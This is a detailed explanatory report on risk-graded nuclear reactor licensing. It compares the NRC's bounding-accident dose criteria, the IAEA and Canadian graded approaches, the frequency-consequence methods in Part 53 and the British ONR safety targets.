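The NRC used to compare accident doses at research reactors with its annual limit for members of the public, which applies to normal operation. When it lowered that limit from 0.5 to 0.1 rem in 1994, for reasons that had little to do with accidents, the accident criterion fell too. An appeal board had ruled in 1972, when the limit was still 0.5 rem, that the limits for normal operation were unduly restrictive as a test for accidents. The NRC cited that ruling, from a case about Columbia University's reactor, when it raised the criterion to 1 rem in 2024.

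The new figure comes from the Environmental Protection Agency's guides for radiological emergencies. The guides recommend that people shelter indoors or evacuate if they would otherwise receive between 1 and 5 rem in the first hours or days, and recommend no protective action below 1 rem. If a research reactor meets the criterion, its neighbours should not have to shelter or evacuate even in the assumed accident. This is a much better basis than a limit meant for routine releases.

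These criteria test a design on paper and are not doses that the NRC allows people to receive. The analyst applies them to an imaginary person who stands at the worst spot outside the fence and takes no protective action.

#### A simpler proof for a stricter limit

The table shows that an applicant for a research reactor can rely on one bounding release in exchange for a stricter limit on the calculated accident dose, 1 rem instead of the 25 rem allowed for a power reactor. An applicant for a power reactor has to meet the General Design Criteria and submit a far more detailed safety case. The greater freedom over siting that Adams describes is part of the same exchange.

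The stricter limit makes up for some of the missing analysis. If the true worst accident at a research reactor released 25 times as much radioactive material as the assumed one, the dose to the imaginary person would be at most 25 rem, which the NRC accepts in a power reactor's siting analysis. The margin is somewhat wider than this, because the 1 rem limit covers the whole accident, while a power reactor applicant calculates the dose at the nearest boundary over only the worst two hours.

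Since the 2024 rule, applicants can also do the reverse and accept the more demanding procedure for a testing facility to use its 25 rem criterion.

The 2024 rule also made the terms easier for operators by raising the dose criterion tenfold without requiring a much fuller analysis in return. The NRC argued that a standard of 0.1 rem was too strict for an accident and that 25 rem was too high for reactors with such a low risk. The reasoning is sound, but the higher criterion leaves less margin for accidents that nobody thought of.

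### Hypothetical or merely credible

Commercial developers may soon be able to use the same kind of proof. *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (NRC, 2026) proposed Part 57, which would require a design to meet the 1 rem criterion to enter the lighter licensing route. The rule was not yet final in late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under Executive Order 14300.

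NRC staff members Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy (2026), in *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57*, told the agency's advisory committee that applicants could meet the criterion using either the MHA or the maximum credible accident (MCA), a less conservative bounding accident that takes more analysis to justify.

In both methods, the applicant assumes damage to the barriers that hold fission products, the highest permitted leak rates, the failure of one safety-related component and unfavourable weather. The methods differ in how the applicant derives the source term. For an MHA, the applicant assumes a severe release that is physically possible, however unlikely. For an MCA, the applicant can leave out physically unrealistic or excessively conservative assumptions and consider only events that are credible for the reactor's technology, safety systems and operating conditions. The applicant may use modern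 risk methods to support those judgements.

The MHA is quicker and cheaper to prepare, and it suits a simple reactor with few active systems. But its larger source term may force the developer to buy more land and apply strict quality rules to more components. An MCA costs more to prepare but can justify a closer site boundary and fewer safety-related components. The NRC acknowledges that "two identical reactor designs could, in principle, yield different site boundary distances". It considers both outcomes acceptable because the calculated dose at each boundary would be below 1 rem.

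In the Davis figures, for one of the weather conditions that MNRC modelled, the thyroid dose falls from 9.4 millirem at 93 metres to 0.72 at 480 metres, a factor of 13. In that weather, a developer using an MHA might need a fence 480 metres from its reactor. A second developer with an identical reactor, who uses an MCA and justifies a source term 13 times smaller, could report the same dose with a fence at 93 metres and would need less than 4% of the land.

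Both reactors contain the same radioactive material and would release the same amount in an accident. The MCA may well describe that accident more accurately, and an unnecessarily large site costs money. But people near the smaller site would depend on the analysis for protection that people near the larger one get from distance. Developers also have the most to gain from an MCA where land is expensive, which often means more people live nearby. The case for the smaller site depends on the evidence for the smaller source term, and a new design has little operating experience to provide that evidence.

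### When the assumed accident is not the worst

MNRC describes the split fuel element as the most severe accident for TRIGA reactors, but the same document also describes an accident with a much higher public dose.

In this scenario the reactor tank loses all its water. At 1 MW the fuel would not overheat, but it would lose its shielding. An hour after shutdown, the dose rate directly above the core would be 1,680 rem an hour, enough to deliver a fatal dose within minutes. Gamma rays would also pass through the thin steel roof, and the air would scatter some of them back to the ground outside, an effect called skyshine. Someone who stood at the fence for 24 hours would receive 192 millirem. That is more than 300 times the dose from the MHA, and almost twice the 100 millirem criterion for research reactors at the time.

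The exposure would last about a day because of the building's layout. A reactor operator could connect a fire hose to the city water supply in about 15 minutes and pour water onto the core. But the water would leak into an underground room that holds about 60,000 gallons, and could not cover the core until that room was full. At 43 gallons a minute, this would take just under 24 hours. The university originally needed the hose connection for emergency cooling at 2 MW, and kept it for operation at 1 MW to restore the shielding.

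This result does not strictly contradict the definition of an MHA, which covers only releases of fission products, because none escape in the dry-tank accident. But a person at the fence would still receive the dose, and an operator who analysed only the MHA would miss it. The NRC dealt with this problem in its 2024 rule. The proposed version referred to an accidental release of radioactive material, and the final version requires operators to also count direct and scattered radiation from an unshielded source inside the building. The Davis reactor still passes that test, but with a margin of about 5, compared with almost 1,800 for the MHA.

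The reactor has also had a real fuel leak. In the late 1990s the cladding of one element began to leak about half an hour after the reactor started up for a run at 1 MW. The pool was full and nobody was in the reactor room. Air monitors detected the leak and switched the ventilation to recirculation, but then reached the top of their range, so staff never accurately determined how much radioactivity left the building. They measured 40 millirem an hour outside the reactor room door and less than 1 millirem an hour at the fence. These readings are consistent with a single failed element doing little harm off site, but they cannot confirm the calculated release. The leak also shows that cladding can fail during ordinary operation as well as in a handling accident.

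#### A limit on fuel as a backstop

The proposed Part 57 would also limit each reactor to 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium in total, in case something worse than the analysed accident happens. Less fuel means less decay heat and less material to release. The dose criterion alone would not exclude large reactors because, as the NRC points out, even a big power station could meet it if its fence were far enough away.

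This limit would replace severe accident analysis, in which engineers study what happens once the safety systems have failed. It is a rough measure, because a tonne of fuel in one design can hold far more fission products than a tonne in another. The staff recognised that there might be a better test, and asked the public whether to use one, such as a limit on how fast the core would heat up if no heat could escape. Still, the weight of the fuel is easy to check, and checking it requires no judgement about which accidents are credible.

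#### Who decides what is credible

The applicant proposes the bounding accident and the regulator decides whether to accept it. They have little to dispute for a TRIGA reactor, because many safety committees have examined the same fuel and the same list of accidents over several decades. A new type of reactor has no such history. Bekker (2023), in *Maximum Hypothetical Accident Analysis for the Natura Resources Molten Salt Research Reactor*, had to devise an accident for a reactor planned at Abilene Christian University in Texas. The reactor's fuel is dissolved in hot liquid salt, so there is no cladding to split. Bekker assumed that a pipe broke and spilled all the fuel salt while the site lost electrical power. The thesis shows how much an applicant with an unfamiliar design has to decide before calculating anything, although it was not itself a licensing analysis.

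An MCA involves even more judgement, because the applicant must defend every event it leaves out. The NRC advises applicants to discuss their choice of method with its staff before they apply. This should prevent wasted work, but the two sides may settle some of the most important assumptions before the formal review begins. The advisory committee would be the main source of independent technical advice, and opponents could challenge the assumptions if they obtained a hearing.

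Reviewers also have to check the arithmetic, even at a well-studied reactor. In a 2022 safety evaluation for the Davis reactor, NRC staff examined the doses from argon-41, a radioactive gas the reactor releases in normal operation. The operator's annual reports put the public dose at 10.36 millirem for 2009 and 12.80 for 2020, both above the 10 millirem constraint on airborne releases. When the staff asked about these doses, the operator found errors in its calculations and submitted corrected figures for all 12 years. The dose for 2020 fell to 1.50 millirem, and the staff's own calculations agreed with the new values.

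The mistakes had made the reactor look worse than it was, and the staff noticed them partly because two of the figures were over the limit. An error that made the dose look too small would have been easier to miss. The staff were also reviewing an application to renew the reactor's licence at the time, and most research reactors will no longer go through that kind of review.

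## Applying one set of requirements in different depth

In the United States, a reactor's class determines which rules apply to it. The IAEA instead recommends one list of requirements for all research reactors. Operators argue case by case how much work each requirement warrants at their reactor, and the regulator accepts or rejects the argument.

The IAEA's SSR-3, *Safety of Research Reactors*, lists more than 80 numbered requirements, on matters as different as safety policy, shutdown systems and lifting equipment. The IAEA's 2023 guide to the graded approach, SSG-22 (Rev. 1), goes through them in order and explains which ones an operator can grade, and how. National regulators choose whether to adopt these standards, which are binding only on the IAEA's own operations and on projects it assists.

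### From hazard category to individual requirements

The first step is to rate the reactor's hazard as high, medium or low, according to how far a radiological hazard could reach. SSR-3 lists eleven factors to consider:

- the reactor's power
- the potential source term
- the amount and enrichment of the nuclear material
- spent fuel, high-pressure systems, heating systems and stored flammable materials
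- the type of fuel
- the type and mass of the coolant, the moderator (which slows neutrons) and the reflector (which sends escaping neutrons back into the core)
- how much reactivity could enter the core and how quickly, and the features that control it
- the quality of the containment or other confinement
- the reactor's experiments and tests
- the site, including external hazards and the people nearby
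- how easily the reactor's configuration can change

The IAEA gives no formula for combining these factors and no power level at which high hazard begins. Its examples of medium-hazard reactors run at up to "a few megawatts", so an 8 MW reactor could reasonably go in either group. A 2 MW reactor with a high-pressure test loop might count as high hazard.

In the second step, the operator asks, for each requirement, what would happen if the equipment or activity it covers failed. The answer determines how rigorous the analysis should be, how often staff test the equipment, and who has to approve the work. The reactor's category is only a starting point. Even at a high-hazard reactor, an experienced worker can write the procedure for a simple job on non-radioactive equipment, and a maintenance supervisor can review it. The procedure for starting the reactor needs more detail and a more thorough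 review.

Operators of low-hazard reactors can also use wide safety margins to reduce the amount of analysis. They can combine several accidents into one that is worse than any of them, as in a maximum hypothetical accident, and show that even this would meet the dose criteria. At a high-hazard reactor the combined accident might exceed those criteria, so the operator has to analyse more accidents individually.

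For earthquakes, the IAEA recommends first assuming that the reactor's entire radioactive inventory escapes. If the consequences would still be acceptable for workers, the public and the environment, the operator can skip further seismic study. Only very small reactors are likely to pass. Figures scaled up from the Davis reactor suggest that someone at the fence of a 1 MW reactor could receive more than 1,000 rem if all the iodine, krypton and xenon escaped from the fuel. The same calculation for a 5-watt reactor gives less than 0.01 rem.

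### What stays the same at every reactor

Most requirements have a fixed part and a part that the operator can grade.

| Subject | The same at every reactor | Can vary with the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The reactor can shut down and stay shut down, even if one part of the shutdown system fails | Number of backup channels; amount of monitoring |
| Accident analysis | The operator identifies the events that could start an accident and compares the resulting doses with set criteria | Depth of analysis; use of bounding accidents |
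| Confinement | The operator controls planned radioactive releases | Pressure-retaining containment, or an ordinary building with suitable ventilation |
| Fuel storage | Stored fuel cannot start a chain reaction, and staff can track each element | Separate cooled pool, space in the reactor pool, or dry storage |
| Safety committee | A committee independent of the reactor manager advises the operator | Size, membership and frequency of meetings |
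| Training | Every reactor has a training programme, with the same theoretical content | Reactor-specific content; refresher training from a few days to a few weeks a year |

Some requirements cannot be graded at all. Every operator has to prevent unauthorised access, for instance, and test any software on which safety depends.

The same requirement can mean less work at a small reactor. Every operator has to look for events that could start an accident, but if a reactor has no cooling pumps, its operator only has to record why pump failure doesn't apply, without analysing it. If regulators instead sort reactors into fixed classes, the rules for small reactors may leave out a requirement, which makes an unusual hazard easier to miss.

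The boundary between the fixed and variable parts can be hard to draw. The IAEA does not allow grading of the rule that no single failure may disable a main safety function, but it allows a low-hazard reactor to have less redundancy. An operator and a regulator could agree on the rule and still disagree about how many backup channels it requires.

### Emergency cooling at three reactors

SSR-3 requires an emergency core cooling system "as required" to prevent fuel damage if the reactor loses its coolant. The operator therefore has to decide whether the reactor needs one and, if so, how elaborate it should be.

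A critical assembly is a very low-power arrangement of fuel that physicists use to study chain reactions. If one ran at 100 W for a year, its decay heat an hour after shutdown would be about 1 W. The operator still has to do a safety analysis, but where the fuel can safely sit in air, that analysis can show that the assembly needs no emergency cooling.

A 1 MW pool reactor would probably count as medium hazard. The IAEA suggests that a simple system for replacing lost pool water could be enough. The Davis reactor does not need such a system for cooling at 1 MW, but the university kept its hose connection to restore the shielding. An operator who follows the IAEA's list should notice the need for shielding, since it is part of one of the three main safety functions that every reactor must fulfil.

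A 20 MW reactor would almost certainly count as high hazard. Just after shutdown it gives off about 1.4 MW of decay heat. According to the Way–Wigner formula, this falls to 140 kW in about four and a half hours, roughly what a 2 MW reactor gives off just after shutdown. Since air cooling may stop being enough at around 2 MW, the larger reactor could need emergency cooling for several hours, though the exact time depends on the core design. The IAEA's example for a high-hazard reactor is a system that collects leaked water in a sump and pumps it back to the core. Any emergency cooling system that a reactor needs must work despite any single failure, and the operator cannot grade this part of the requirement.

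These are examples, and a reactor's own analysis can lead to a different answer. For the 10 MW reactor in Missouri, the analysis showed that no emergency cooling system is needed.

Staffing also varies with the hazard. A high-hazard reactor may need shifts around the clock, with separate maintenance and technical teams. At a small reactor, one person can do several jobs, as long as functions such as radiation protection remain independent. Every reactor needs a manager who is directly responsible for safe operation and cannot delegate that responsibility.

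### Canada's graded approach

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) uses a similar method for the nuclear activities it licenses. Its *REGDOC-3.5.3, Regulatory Fundamentals, Version 3* defines the method as matching the level of analysis, the depth of documentation and the actions needed to comply to the facility's risks and particular characteristics. The operator's record also affects how closely the CNSC supervises it. Whatever the grading, the operator must meet the requirements, keep sufficient safety margins and maintain several independent layers of protection.

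An applicant can also propose a different way to meet a requirement. Water-cooled reactors, for example, use water-based systems for emergency cooling, but the designer of a new type might rely on air that circulates without pumps. The applicant would have to show that the air removes enough heat to keep the fuel intact. The applicant may support such a proposal with a cost-benefit analysis, but the alternative has to provide the same level of safety.

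CNSC guidance for small modular reactors, which are power reactors smaller than conventional ones, describes grading as "not a relaxation of requirements". A small reactor can even face stricter demands if its design is unfamiliar. When it is less certain how a facility will operate, the CNSC may require stronger containment, extra instruments, more frequent inspections or tighter operating limits.

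In April 2025 the CNSC gave Ontario Power Generation a licence to build a BWRX-300 reactor at Darlington. The reactor is designed to produce about 300 MW of electricity, which is small only in comparison with other power stations. Canada kept its usual separation between construction and operating licences for this first small modular reactor, so the utility needs another licence to operate it.

#### The 20 kW reactor that can run unattended

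The Royal Military College in Kingston, Ontario, has a much smaller reactor, a 20 kW SLOWPOKE-2 used for research and training. It is the only type of reactor licensed in Canada to run unattended in automatic mode, according to the college's *SLOWPOKE Nuclear Reactors in Canada*. The encyclopaedia entry *SLOWPOKE reactor* states that an early version could run unattended for 4 hours at first and for 18 hours from 1973.

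The argument for leaving the reactor unattended is based on the physics of its core. If the controls failed and the power rose, the core would heat up and the chain reaction would weaken until it stopped. As the core cooled, the reaction would start again. According to CNSC's *A Licence Renewal* (2023), a staff review of the reactor, these swings would get smaller until the power settled at a steady level, without anyone intervening.

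This works partly because of a limit on excess reactivity, which is the most reactivity the core could have with its controls out. The 2013 licence set it at 4.0 mk (thousandths), so each generation of neutrons could be at most about 0.4% larger than the last. At roughly 6.5 mk, a uranium-235 reactor no longer depends on the small share of neutrons that appear after a delay, and its power can surge almost instantly. The college asked to raise the limit to 4.3 mk to use the fuel for longer. CNSC staff supported the change after reviewing simulations and measurements from a similar SLOWPOKE-2.

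The rest of the design is also simple. According to the Royal Military College of Canada's *Application for the Renewal of the Non-Power Reactor Operating Licence* (2023), water cools the core by natural convection, without pumps, and 4.4 metres of water above the core shields the staff. The core is in a sealed container that the college's staff may not open. If the control rod fails, they can shut the reactor down with capsules of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. Nobody working at the facility has ever received as much as 0.1 rem in a year, the Canadian limit for members of the public.

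But the college still had to satisfy the regulator in the same 14 areas that CNSC staff assess at every facility, from accident analysis to security and transport. Its licence is in Class IA, which covers all Canadian reactors, including power stations. The college also needed qualified operators, even though it had permission to leave the reactor unattended. The facility had three employees who directly supported its work, and six people certified to operate the reactor in automatic mode, three of whom could also operate it manually.

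The oversight was light but not negligible. CNSC staff carried out nine inspections in ten years and found several minor breaches, including five concerning training. In 2022 they asked the college to add high winds and tornadoes to its safety analysis. The college also supplied a flood analysis, which found that water would have to rise more than 1.8 metres to reach the reactor. When the college replaced the fuel in 2021, for the first time in 36 years, CNSC staff inspected the work and reviewed a separate analysis of how to prevent a chain reaction outside the core. A schedule based only on reactor power would not have included these extra checks.

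The single list is still a burden on such a small organisation. Since 2018 the college has had to follow a general Canadian standard for managing nuclear facilities, with requirements on contractors, records and business continuity. Grading can shorten the documents, but someone still has to write and update them. The college's safety committee, however, normally meets only once a year, the kind of adjustment the IAEA recommends for small reactors.

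### Judgement or fixed classes

Judgement suits unusual designs because a regulator can look at the actual hazard. It also avoids sudden jumps in the requirements. Under the old American rule, a small power increase that crossed 10 MW could turn a research reactor into a testing facility, which required a hearing and a longer environmental review. Under the IAEA's method, the same increase would matter only where it changed the analysis of a particular requirement.

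The main drawback is that applicants cannot easily predict the result. The college in Kingston applied for a 10-year licence but said it would welcome 20 years. CNSC staff recommended 10, but the Commission, the independent tribunal that decides, granted 20 (CNSC, *Commission renews the Royal Military College of Canada’s SLOWPOKE-2 reactor operating licence*, 2023). Nuclear Engineering International reported that another SLOWPOKE-2, at École Polytechnique de Montréal, received 10 years. The operators' requests or circumstances may explain the difference, but under a fixed class both would have known their licence length in advance.

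Uncertainty about what equipment is required can be expensive, while a longer licence than expected does little harm. A developer who learns late in a review that its reactor needs a second cooling system may have to redesign the building. Clear rules also help small organisations that cannot afford long technical arguments. Prescriptive rules specify exactly what an operator must do. The CNSC itself considers them better suited to small organisations that want simplicity, to mature industries, and to hazards where research supports a numerical limit.

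Judgement also requires a regulator that understands the reactor well enough to challenge the operator. This is harder for countries with few nuclear facilities. The IAEA accepts that a country whose most hazardous installation is a single low-hazard research reactor can manage with fewer regulatory resources, but its regulator may have nobody who can tell whether the operator has applied a requirement too lightly. The regulator could hire outside experts or copy another country's classes, and copying is probably safer if the reactor is a common type.

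Advocates of fixed classes also worry about pressure from operators. An operator can ask for many small concessions, each reasonable on its own, and the regulator may never consider their combined effect. A fixed rule gives officials a simple reason to refuse, and outsiders can see when they make an exception.

In 2007, the NRU research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, stayed shut after the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) found that its operator had not connected two cooling pumps to an earthquake-resistant backup power supply. The shutdown caused a shortage of medical isotopes. Parliament passed a law allowing the reactor to run for 120 days without the connection, and in January 2008 the government removed Linda Keen as the CNSC's president. Because the CNSC had insisted on a specific piece of equipment, Parliament had to overrule it in public. If the dispute had been about how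 thoroughly to apply a general requirement, officials could have given way much more quietly.

Supporters of judgement can reply that fixed classes depend on judgement too. Someone has to choose the threshold, usually before seeing the reactors it will apply to, and a poor choice can last for decades. American regulators used the 10 MW threshold from 1958 until 2025 without a documented technical basis. Fixed classes also give developers a reason to design a reactor just below the threshold, even if a slightly larger one would be safer.

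Regulators can make judgement more accountable by recording and publishing it. The IAEA recommends that operators document their expert judgements and submit them for review. In Canada, the staff's recommendations are public, and the CNSC states that the government cannot overturn the Commission's decisions, although the NRU case showed that Parliament can. But some choices are becoming less visible. In the Kingston case, CNSC staff proposed moving the reactor's operating limits from the licence, where any change needed the Commission's approval, to a companion handbook signed by a staff director.

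Publishing the reasons for a decision helps outsiders check it, but does not help an applicant predict it. Numerical targets for accident doses and frequencies, such as those used in Britain, can narrow the range of possible decisions without prescribing the design. A fixed class is usually better for a familiar reactor with a long operating record, because further expert argument is unlikely to reveal much. A new design needs case-by-case judgement, since nobody yet knows which of its features a class should be based on.

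## Scaling requirements to calculated risk

A bounding accident shows how bad a release could be, but not how often to expect one. Many power reactor developers now estimate both for each important accident, and the regulator uses the two estimates together to decide how much protection the plant needs.

The usual method is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts start with a failure, such as a leaking pipe, and estimate how often it happens. They then trace the paths the accident could take as each safety system works or fails. Multiplying the frequency of the initial failure by the probabilities along a path gives the path's frequency, and a dose calculation gives its consequence.

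### The frequency-consequence curve

In the United States, the best-known method for using these results is in NEI 18-04, a guide that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, issued in August 2019. A project led by the utility Southern Company and partly funded by the Department of Energy produced the guide. The Licensing Modernization Project's *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* describes that project. The NRC has endorsed the method for reactors not cooled by ordinary water.

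The guide plots each accident sequence on a chart of frequency against the dose a person at the site boundary would receive over 30 days. A curve on the chart sets a target dose for each frequency.

| How often the sequence occurs | Category | Target dose |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 years | Anticipated event | 0.1 rem at once a year, rising to 1 rem at once in 10 years |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Anticipated event | 1 rem |
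| Once in 100 to 10,000 years | Design-basis event | Rises from 1 to 25 rem |
| Once in 10,000 to 2 million years | Beyond-design-basis event | Rises from 25 to 750 rem |

A dose of 750 rem would probably be fatal, so the curve allows it only for extremely rare accidents. Staying under the curve is not enough for approval. The designer also has to add up the risk from all accident sequences, because otherwise an analyst could split one serious accident into many narrow versions that each seem rare enough. The frequencies are for the whole plant, so an analyst can't treat twelve small reactors at one site separately.

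A hypothetical small reactor has two ways to remove decay heat, a powered cooling system and a passive one in which air circulates by itself. A coolant pipe leaks about once in 50 years. The powered system fails in 1 out of 20 leaks, and the passive system fails 1 out of every 1,000 times it is needed.

| What happens after the leak | Frequency | Dose | Target dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered cooling works | Once in about 50 years | 0.01 rem | 1 rem |
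| Powered cooling fails, passive cooling works | Once in 1,000 years | 0.5 rem | 5 rem |
| Both fail | Once in 1 million years | 50 rem | About 480 rem |

All three sequences are under the curve. To find out which equipment keeps them there, the designer repeats the calculation without each system in turn. Without passive cooling, the 50 rem accident would happen once in 1,000 years. The target at that frequency is 5 rem, so the plant would fail. Without powered cooling, the accident would happen once in 50,000 years, where the target is about 70 rem, so the plant would still pass.

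The passive system is therefore safety-related, which means it has to meet the strictest rules on design, manufacture and testing. The designer then repeats the analysis of the design-basis events with pessimistic assumptions and only the safety-related equipment working. The dose has to stay within 25 rem.

Under that test, the powered system could be an ordinary commercial product. But the margin is thin without it, so the designer would probably put it in a middle class, with some extra requirements on reliability and testing. Equipment that makes no real difference to safety needs no special treatment. Grading equipment this way within a single plant can save a developer a lot of money, because nuclear-grade parts are expensive and few companies make them.

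### What Part 53 requires

The NRC based a complete set of licensing rules on this kind of analysis in 10 CFR Part 53, in force since 29 April 2026. Applicants can use Part 53 for any commercial reactor, whatever its size or coolant, or they can still use the older routes, Parts 50 and 52. Part 53 has no power tiers and allows lighter requirements where a reactor's own safety analysis supports them.

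The eCFR's *Analysis requirements* section, the central rule, requires an applicant to carry out a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two. The results help determine which accidents the plant must be designed for, which equipment is safety-related, whether there are enough layers of protection, and what controls the operator needs. The owner must update the analysis at least every five years until the plant closes permanently.

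The applicant also has to analyse a set of design-basis accidents without using probabilities, relying only on safety-related equipment and the operator actions the rules cover. The dose limit for these accidents is the usual 25 rem, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). For all other accidents, applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, and the NRC decides whether to accept them.

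Part 53 leaves out the General Design Criteria, so developers of reactors without water cooling no longer have to request exemptions, but they have to work out more of the safety case themselves. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an analysis by a research group that supports nuclear power, criticises the rule for not clearly defining what is safe enough. It predicts that most applicants will use established benchmarks to reduce the risk of refusal. That seems likely, since a company that invents its own measure has to persuade the NRC to accept both the measure and the result.

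#### What the NRC dropped along the way

An earlier draft of the rule included the NRC's quantitative health objectives. Under these, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk that people nearby already face of dying in an accident or from cancer. The NRC replaced them with the more general requirement for a risk measure that the applicant proposes. An analyst quoted by Utility Dive said the change would let applicants show they had fully evaluated safety without having to use a specific set of tools.

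The final version also omits a requirement to keep doses from routine releases "as low as is reasonably achievable". According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC thought it was enough to refer to its general radiation protection rules.

The third requirement deleted from the draft would have made designers limit the radioactive release if a large airliner hit the plant. In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) argued that attacks like those of September 11 had become much less likely, that the main benefit of the existing requirement was better knowledge of the plant, and that Part 53 applicants would gain most of that knowledge anyway. It concluded that the cost was no longer justified. This is one of the weaker uses of the risk argument, because attackers choose their targets and adapt to defences, which makes past frequency a poor guide to what they will do next.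 The NRC still requires a separate security analysis.

### The option for reactors that could do little harm

For a very small reactor, a full PRA may cost more than it is worth. An earlier NRC staff draft of Part 53 addressed this with two sets of rules. Framework A relied heavily on PRA. Framework B, which was closer to the traditional approach, started with fixed safety analyses and used risk calculations as a check.

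The NRC's *Alternative Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Approaches to Advanced Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains that, under Framework B, applicants could have replaced the PRA with an "alternative evaluation for risk insights". They would have had to show that even a bounding accident had limited consequences off site. As with research reactors, a mild enough worst case would have made frequency estimates unnecessary. A reactor that failed this test could still have received a licence, but would have needed a PRA.

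The commissioners removed Framework B in March 2024 and told the staff to develop options for using its ideas elsewhere. The staff left the alternative out of the remaining proposal because so many other parts of that proposal used PRA results, including the measures of overall risk that every applicant had to provide.

Many companies and industry groups objected when the NRC asked for comments. Some pointed out that Kairos Power had received a construction permit for its Hermes test reactor without a strict PRA approach. The NRC partly conceded by allowing other systematic risk evaluations, although it acknowledged that these were still under development. The Breakthrough Institute thinks this will help designs that lack the data for a full PRA.

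But the NRC refused to let applicants base the whole case on one maximum hypothetical accident. A developer also has to classify equipment, decide on staffing and set up operating programmes, and the NRC found that deriving all of this from a single event "does not comport to any systematic engineering approach".

Weeks later, the agency proposed to accept a bounding accident under Part 57. The two positions are compatible if the bounding accident only determines who may use the lighter rules and other rules cover equipment and staffing, but they are harder to reconcile if it also determines most of the later requirements. The developer of a reactor small enough for either route could need quite different evidence depending on the route chosen.

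### Emergency zones sized by dose

American power stations normally plan for direct exposure to radiation within about 10 miles and for contaminated food and water within about 50. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) created an alternative based on calculated dose. Under this alternative, the emergency planning zone is the area where a member of the public would receive more than 1 rem in the 96 hours after a release, according to GlobalSpec, a trade publication. This threshold matches the federal guides on sheltering and evacuation, but is separate from the 25 rem limit used to test the plant's design.

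Suppose an accident at a small reactor would give a dose of 5 rem over 96 hours at 100 metres, and the dose is inversely proportional to distance to the power of 1.5, roughly as in the Davis figures. The dose drops to 1 rem at about 290 metres, so if the fence is 400 metres from the reactor, the planning zone can end at the site boundary and contain no homes. If the release were ten times larger, the zone would extend to about 1,360 metres, almost a kilometre beyond the fence.

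The NRC had already accepted this reasoning in one case. Its 2019 early site permit for Clinch River allowed the Tennessee Valley Authority to plan for a zone ending either at the site boundary or at two miles, depending on the reactor it chose.

A plant whose emergency planning zone ends at the site boundary does not need a dedicated radiological emergency plan for the surrounding area. The NRC still requires the operator to hold drills, consider hazards from neighbouring facilities, and describe the resources available to keep contaminated food and water from reaching people.

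In *NRC's Risky Rule Change Ignores History* (2023), Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the NRC's decision reckless. He argues that past disasters have shown that a workable emergency plan is the key to limiting suffering and loss of life. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which reviews off-site emergency plans for nuclear plants, also objected while the NRC was writing the rule.

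Their best argument is that an emergency plan should protect people if the safety analysis is wrong, which a zone based on that analysis can't fully do. If the engineers have overlooked an accident, the reactor will lack equipment to deal with it and the neighbours will lack a plan. The rule also lets applicants consider how likely accidents are, so a severe accident may not affect the zone if its calculated frequency is low enough.

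On the other hand, a fixed 10-mile zone makes little sense for a reactor that holds a thousandth of the radioactive material of a large one. Detailed plans take local governments time and money, and an unnecessary evacuation can kill frail people. Police and fire services can respond outside a planning zone, though they will probably be slower without prior training. A modest minimum zone for new designs, which the NRC could remove after some years of operation, would answer much of the objection at a lower cost than the old rule.

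### Bringing the approach to large reactors

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to carry many of these ideas into Parts 50 and 52, the rules that cover today's large power stations. The package runs to 553 pages and contains 17 separate measures, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The main changes to grading are in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*:

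- **Accidents.** New definitions and draft guidance would sort events into design-basis and beyond-design-basis groups, using numerical thresholds.
- **Design rules.** Applicants could propose risk-based alternatives to fixed acceptance criteria, and could depart from the General Design Criteria without an exemption.
- **Quality assurance.** A voluntary new standard would match the checks on each component to its importance for safety.
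- **Siting.** Lower-consequence power reactors would form Tier 1 and follow simpler rules, while the rest would be in Tier 2.
- **Emergency planning.** Every type of reactor could use the dose-based method, including large ones.
- **Plant changes.** Operators could use PRA results to show that a modification is too minor to need prior NRC approval.

The NRC estimates total savings of $1.86 billion for itself and the industry, or about $800 million at a 7% discount rate. Comments closed on 31 August. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that the agency expected to publish the final rule in December, although the agency's September schedule lists the siting rules for February.

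Most of the new methods would be optional. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that "the name of the game right now is optionality". Operators wouldn't have to redo analyses that already work, but each applicant will tend to choose the method that gives its plant the lightest requirements. The NRC therefore has to make sure that every method gives adequate protection by itself, since it can't count on problems missed under a lenient method being caught under a strict one.

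The data are much better for large plants. American operators have run water-cooled power reactors for decades, so analysts have failure records for pumps, valves and generators.

### Britain's targets and the duty to go further

British regulators have combined dose and frequency for many years. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes two values for each of its main targets. A new plant should at least meet the basic safety level. The basic safety objective is much stricter, and ONR inspectors don't normally press for more once a plant has reached it. For design-basis faults, the targets for a person off site are:

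| How often the initial fault occurs | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 0.1 rem | 0.001 rem |
| Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | 1 rem | 0.001 rem |
| Less than once in 10,000 years | 10 rem | 0.001 rem |

These values depend on the frequency of the initial fault, while the American curve uses the frequency of the whole sequence. If the designer of the invented reactor above relied only on passive cooling, the dose after a leak would be 0.5 rem, a tenth of the American target. In Britain the same dose would be five times the basic safety level, because the leak happens about once in 50 years and the designer gets no credit for the powered system. ONR also has targets for total risk. The yearly chance that accidents at a site kill any particular person outside it should be below 1 in 10,000, with an objective of 1 in a million.

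An operator that meets the targets must still reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", as the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires of employers. In practice, the operator has to make a safety improvement unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

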